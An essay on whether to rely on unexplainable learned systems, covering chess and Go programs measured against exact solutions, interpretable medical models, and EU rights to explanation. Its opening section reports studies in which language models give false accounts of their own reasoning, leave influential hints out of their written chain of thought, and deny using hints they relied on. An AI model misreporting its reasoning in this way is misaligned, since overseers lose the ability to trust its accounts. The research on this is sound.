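The reasons a language model gives for an answer may not describe how it reached that answer, even when they are fluent enough to tempt readers to skip checking it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of internal signals estimated the rough size of the sum while another determined its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, the method taught in school, which correctly gives 95 but is not the method the model used.

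Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning, like an explanation given afterwards, can omit what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

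In *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning* (2026), William Walden asked models directly about unusual content in their prompts. The models denied relying on hints that the experiments showed they were using, even when the instructions allowed them to use the hints.

These hints were easy to use, so a model could follow one without writing anything about it. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tried hints that took a difficult calculation to use. It reported in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that the models then almost always wrote out enough of the calculation to show they had used the hint. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence about long computations that a model can't do without writing than about small influences on its choice. It can show that a model used a particular method, but the lack of any mention of a hint,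 a bias or a guess is weak evidence that there was none.

People can still check a model's written claims about the problem. If the model writes that 8,051 is not prime because it equals 83 × 97, a reader can multiply the two numbers. The multiplication confirms the answer, whether the model factored the number, remembered the result or guessed.

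## When is it reasonable to hand such a problem to a learned system?

Most answers are harder to check than a pair of factors. For those, whether it is reasonable to use a learned system depends partly on what makes an answer correct.

The rules of chess define the right answer for every position. A computer has already worked it out for endings covered by a tablebase, but nobody can compute it for the opening position. There is no agreed definition of the largest loan a bank should offer a customer. The bank has only its records of past loans and what became of them.

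In a chess ending, a learned system replaces the table of exact answers, and people can count exactly how often it is wrong. In full chess, it gives the best guess available, and people can mostly judge it only by comparing it with other players. When it sets a loan limit, it extends patterns from the bank's records, and two people who know everything about the customer could still disagree about whether the limit is right.

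A learned system computes its own function, which only approximates the one people want, because training doesn't guarantee the right answer for every input. Researchers can measure its errors directly only where they have exact answers. A group at the University of Alberta has done this for leading chess and Go programs.

### Leela Chess Zero against the tablebases

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Its neural network gives each legal move a probability and each position an estimated value. The program can play the most probable move at once, or it can search first. In a search, it runs trials called simulations, in which it tries out moves and the network evaluates the positions they lead to. It keeps an average value for each move and runs most of its simulations on the moves that look promising.

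Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, had the program choose a move in the positions of nine endings with three or four pieces, leaving out those where the choice couldn't affect the result. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. They tested a strong network and an early one that had received little training, each with and without a search of 400 simulations. For the six four-piece endings, which have 20.6 million such positions, the mistakes add up as follows:

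| Network | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 2,061,880 (10%) | 171,936 (0.8%) |
| Strong | 47,581 (0.23%) | 714 (0.0035%) |

Training and search both helped greatly. With three pieces on the board, the strong network made no mistakes when it searched. With four, it still went wrong in about one position in 29,000, while the table is always right.

Mistakes were more common in rare kinds of position. In queen against rook, only 3.4% of the positions are draws. Without search, the strong network made a mistake in about 2% of these draws, compared with 0.15% of the won positions. It also did worse at distances from mate that few positions have. One likely reason is that such positions seldom came up in training, but Haque and colleagues had not yet checked this against the training games.

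Search corrected every mistake in positions close to mate, but elsewhere it sometimes replaced a correct move with a wrong one. In one position, a pawn move wins and a king move only draws. The network alone slightly favors the pawn move, but it gives a higher value to the position after the king move, so the program plays the king move after searches of up to 1,600 simulations. At about 2,200 simulations, the search goes deep enough to confirm that the pawn move wins, and from 2,700 the program plays it. In another position, the program needs about 12,000 simulations to find a winning move. Without the table, someone who stopped the search earlier would not have known that the answer was wrong.

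Even a program that passes this test might not win the game. It could keep a winning position with every move but never get closer to mate, and the rules allow a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. Haque and colleagues did not measure how often Leela would run into this limit, leaving that to later work.

Haque, Husna and colleagues also tried a five-piece ending, queen and rook against queen, using a random 1% of its more than 200 million positions. *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* reports that draws were again much harder to play correctly than wins, and that search again helped a great deal. The network was the best available in May 2021, so a current one may do better.

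### KataGo against exact play in Go

Nobody can build such tables for Go, because the board fills up as the game goes on and the positions don't get simpler. But some Go endgames divide into areas that don't affect each other. A program can solve each area separately and combine the results, much as the binary sum combines the heaps in Nim. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) used an exact solver of this kind to test KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program.

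The hardest test was a set of 22 puzzles from a 1994 book on the mathematics of Go. In each puzzle, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play, but usually only one or two first moves are correct. KataGo's strong network found a correct move in 58% of the puzzles without search and in 74% with a search of 100 visits (similar to Leela's simulations). On 126 mostly easier positions from perfectly played endings, it scored 94% without search and 98% with it.

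Husna and Müller then had KataGo play the winning side of such endings against the solver, with 500 visits per move. KataGo won 90.8% of these matches. One wrong move can lose a match, so a system that is right on about 98% of single moves can fail much more often at the whole task.

More search did not reliably help. When Husna and Müller doubled the number of visits ten times, to 102,400, the strong network's success rate rose at first and then began to fall. In one puzzle with a single winning move, KataGo never chose it, even with 200,000 visits, and put White's chances at 30–34% in a position that White wins by force. In another, it chose a winning move after a small search and a losing one after a larger one. The network seems not to have learned the small differences in value between similar moves, and it often chooses a capture worth slightly less.

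In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator describes search as a way to find out whether the network's initial evaluation of a move was wrong. But the same network also evaluates the later positions, so the search may not correct an error the network makes consistently.

For these puzzles, using a learned system sacrifices accuracy for little gain, because the solver is exact and the theory behind it explains what each area is worth. An approximation can be reasonable when exact answers require too much computation or storage. The full set of eight-piece chess tables would be far too large for most people to store, while a network that plays those endings well fits on an ordinary computer.

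### Chess from the opening

A program's reputation is a poor guide to how close it is to perfect play. Husna and Müller recall that when researchers solved the board game Awari, two leading programs that people had thought almost perfect were found to choose a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time.

Nobody can run that test on full chess or Go, but the programs' games against themselves prove that they make mistakes. Perfect play from a fixed starting position always leads to the same result. If a program plays both sides and White wins some games while Black wins others, the program must have made mistakes in some of them. Haque and colleagues use this argument in their talk, but it can't be used to identify which moves were mistakes.

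An opponent can also look for a program's weaknesses, and a program that defeats the best human players can then lose almost every game. Wang and colleagues trained programs to beat KataGo, and they won more than 99% of games when it didn't search and more than 97% when it searched a little. One of their methods was to surround KataGo's stones, which KataGo failed to detect.

Haque and colleagues conclude that programs of this type are not close to perfect play, and they ask whether this holds a lesson for medicine and safety-critical engineering. Their conclusion fits the Go puzzles better than the four-piece chess endings, where one mistake in 29,000 positions is close to perfect for most purposes.

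A chess player still has good reason to rely on such a program in the opening. The player has no exact method to use instead, and the program is more reliable than the player's own judgement. The harm from a mistake is usually limited to a lost game.

### Are the most useful problems the ones nobody can explain?

A more general argument for delegation is that people use machine learning when they can't write down a rule themselves. The problems that suit it best may therefore be those too complex to explain, and asking for an explanation would miss the point of using it.

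People who make this argument can point to physics. Someone without training who asks why physicists predicted the Higgs boson can either accept a vague summary or study for many years. Most people accept the theory anyway, because specialists vouch for it and physics produces results that everyone can see, such as working radiotherapy. Now suppose a bank's model sets a customer's loan limit at $14,200, using his transactions, his browsing history and the records of millions of similar people. A complete explanation of that limit might involve hundreds of billions of parameters and take someone 10 or 20 years to understand, which would make the model no harder to explain than the physics.

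Other problems may be possible for people to understand but too tedious for anyone to study. A program might flag a $340 withdrawal on a Monday as fraud, but not a $320 withdrawal that day or a $340 withdrawal on a Tuesday. Explaining the difference could take weeks of studying card transactions.

Preferring models with familiar explanations can also reduce accuracy. Suppose two clusters of protein in a tissue sample both indicate cancer, and the slightly more reliable one looks harmless while the other looks alarming. Doctors might prefer a model that relies on the alarming cluster, although it would make more mistakes. The more accurate model can be explained too, by pointing to the harmless-looking cluster and showing how often it accompanies cancer. The doctors would be rejecting an unfamiliar explanation, so the example doesn't show that explaining a model makes it less accurate.

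The comparison with physics also fails, because trained people can follow and use the explanations in a physical theory. Physicists train students who apply the theory to new problems, and rival groups can check a claimed discovery with their own experiments. The 20 years of study for the imagined credit model are hypothetical, and someone who completed them might still be unable to predict the model's decisions.

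A bank also has no table of correct loan limits. If a customer borrows $14,200 and repays it, the bank doesn't learn whether he would have repaid $20,000, and if it turns him down, it doesn't learn whether he would have repaid at all. The bank can check its predictions for groups, for example by seeing whether about 5% of the borrowers with a predicted risk of 5% fail to repay. But this check doesn't determine the right limit for one person, which also depends on how much risk the bank wants to take and which facts about people it may fairly use.

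A problem isn't necessarily complex just because the model used for it is large or hard to explain. Researchers couldn't fully explain a 432-parameter network whose only task is to find the second-largest number in a list. A credit model could have billions of parameters and still predict repayment no better than a simple model that uses a few well-chosen features.

The argument works best for tasks such as recognising objects in photographs. People can't fully describe how they do this, but they can usually see at once whether an answer is right.

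### Interpretable models and the patients with asthma

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that people often don't have to choose between accuracy and understanding, because a model they can read may predict as well as an opaque one. She builds rule-based models for areas such as prison sentencing and medical diagnosis. She also distrusts explanations that people add to an opaque model afterwards. She told the science magazine Nautilus that there could be many of them, and asked, "do you just pick the one you 'want' to be correct?"

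Medical data provide some support for her claim about accuracy. Rich Caruana and colleagues worked with models that give each feature its own curve and add up the results, along with terms for some pairs of features:

y = β + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

A doctor can see from the curve for age how the predicted risk changes as patients get older. With a moderate number of meaningful features, these models were about as accurate as neural networks. With millions of features, as in images, sound or text, the interpretable models tried so far do much worse. So Rudin's case is strong for credit files and medical charts but weak for photographs.

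People can also spot a dangerous pattern more easily in a model they can read, as the pneumonia model that gave asthma patients a lower risk shows. According to Nautilus, a team at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center wanted to treat low-risk patients at home and keep hospital beds for the others. They tried several methods, including neural networks and a program that produced readable rules. The networks were right more often, but one of the program's rules was to send home pneumonia patients who had asthma. The hospital routinely put such patients in intensive care, which worked so well that they almost never developed severe complications. Caruana and colleagues were certain that the networks had learned the same pattern, but it would have been hard to find there.

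Testing the models on more of the hospital's records would not have exposed this error, because the pattern in the records was real. The models had learned to predict which patients did badly under the hospital's existing care, but the doctors needed to know which would do badly at home. This kind of mistake can happen when people have past outcomes but no exact definition of the right answer. Leela's training doesn't have this problem, because checkmate means the same thing in training as in a real game.

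People can also repair a model they can read. In a later pneumonia model made of curves, asthma again appeared to lower the risk, and an expert could remove the effect by setting the asthma term to zero. The age curve had other oddities, such as a sudden rise in risk at 86 and a drop after 100, which might reflect how aggressively doctors treat patients of different ages.

In the Pittsburgh case, the networks scored higher than the interpretable models on the hospital's data, so the case doesn't show that interpretable models are as accurate as opaque ones. The discovery also depended on doctors already knowing that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. A similar rule about a less familiar condition might have looked like a useful finding.

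Some organisations accept lower accuracy for a model they can follow. Nautilus reports that Dmitry Malioutov, a researcher at IBM, offered an insurance company a neural network and a less accurate model made of rules. The company chose the rules, although every percentage point of accuracy mattered to it. Malioutov said its staff could relate to the rules more. This is evidence of what clients want, but Nautilus doesn't report whether the rules led to better decisions.

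### The legal right to an explanation

In the European Union, people may be entitled to an explanation of a system's decision even if the system is accurate. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets people demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer makes a decision about them without human involvement and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered whether providing a formula is enough.

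A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her equal weight. According to the Austrian court, the information she received suggested that her credit was very good. A court-appointed expert thought she should get the formula, her value for each factor and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to provide a list of scores it had calculated with the same rule over about a year, so that she could check this information.

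The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the customer had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this right, and the complexity of the calculation doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. The Court added that the Austrian court might find it enough to tell her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result.

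The ruling comes close to distinguishing between defining a function, tracing its steps and explaining its answer. The words "actually applied" also mean that the account of the decision must be faithful, not just plausible. But the Court's suggestion about different data works only if the company also tells the customer which facts, such as her address, would have to stay the same.

Trade secrets do not automatically remove the right. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the customer may see.

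The Court did not discuss what should happen if no explanation of a model is both short and faithful. Since complexity is no excuse, a company in that position would have good reason to choose a simpler model for such decisions, even if it is somewhat less accurate.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a second right to an explanation. Under the wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, they can ask what role an AI system played in a decision about them and what the main elements of the decision were. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act, if the decision has serious effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Assessing loan applications is a high-risk use, according to Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025).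 Unlike the GDPR right, Article 86 can also apply when a person makes the final decision using the system's output.

It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but a law passed shortly before then postponed the rules for classifying high-risk systems. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, these rules and the main duties of the companies involved now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in the annex. The postponement covers part of Chapter III, while the European Commission's *Article 86* places the right in Chapter IX. Article 86 therefore seems to apply already, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems do not apply yet.

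The amended text, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, also exempts high-risk systems already in use before the new date unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Read literally, this could deny the new right to customers of a bank that uses an older system. The GDPR right does not depend on these dates.

### Conditions for handing a problem over

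Four conditions make it more reasonable to rely on a learned system that nobody can explain. The right answer has an exact definition, people can check each answer cheaply, they can undo mistakes, and nobody has a claim to reasons. The problems discussed so far meet them to different degrees:

| Problem | Exact definition | Cheap check | Reversible mistakes | Someone is owed reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
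| Factoring a number | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chess ending with a tablebase | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chess from the opening | Yes | No | Mostly | No |
| Sending a pneumonia patient home | No | No | Not always | Yes |
| Setting a loan limit | No | No | Partly | Yes |

An easy check can make up for the lack of an explanation, because people can reject wrong answers before acting on them. It is most useful when it covers every answer, not just those from a trial period. In 1996, Adrian Thompson of Sussex University used software to evolve a circuit that told two tones apart almost perfectly. Some of its parts had no connection to the rest, but the circuit failed without them because it relied on faint electromagnetic interference between neighbouring parts. It also stopped working when Thompson copied the design to other components or the temperature changed, so anyone using such a circuit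 would need to keep checking it.

People who can't check an answer in advance may still discover and correct a mistake later, but only if they see its consequences. A bank notices when a borrower fails to repay, but not when it turns away someone who would have repaid. It could go on making the second mistake for years, even though each refusal would be easy to reverse. Lending small amounts to some applicants it would normally reject would give it evidence about these mistakes, at the cost of some bad loans.

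A person still has a claim to reasons when a model is more accurate. A bank could have an employee make the final decision, but this helps the customer only if the employee has reasons beyond the system's score. The bank could also use the opaque model as a benchmark for a readable one. If both predict repayment equally well, the bank has little reason to use the opaque one. If the opaque model predicts clearly better, the bank can look at the customers for whom the two models' predictions differ. It may find a feature that the readable model lacks, or a pattern like the one for asthma that the bank should not use.
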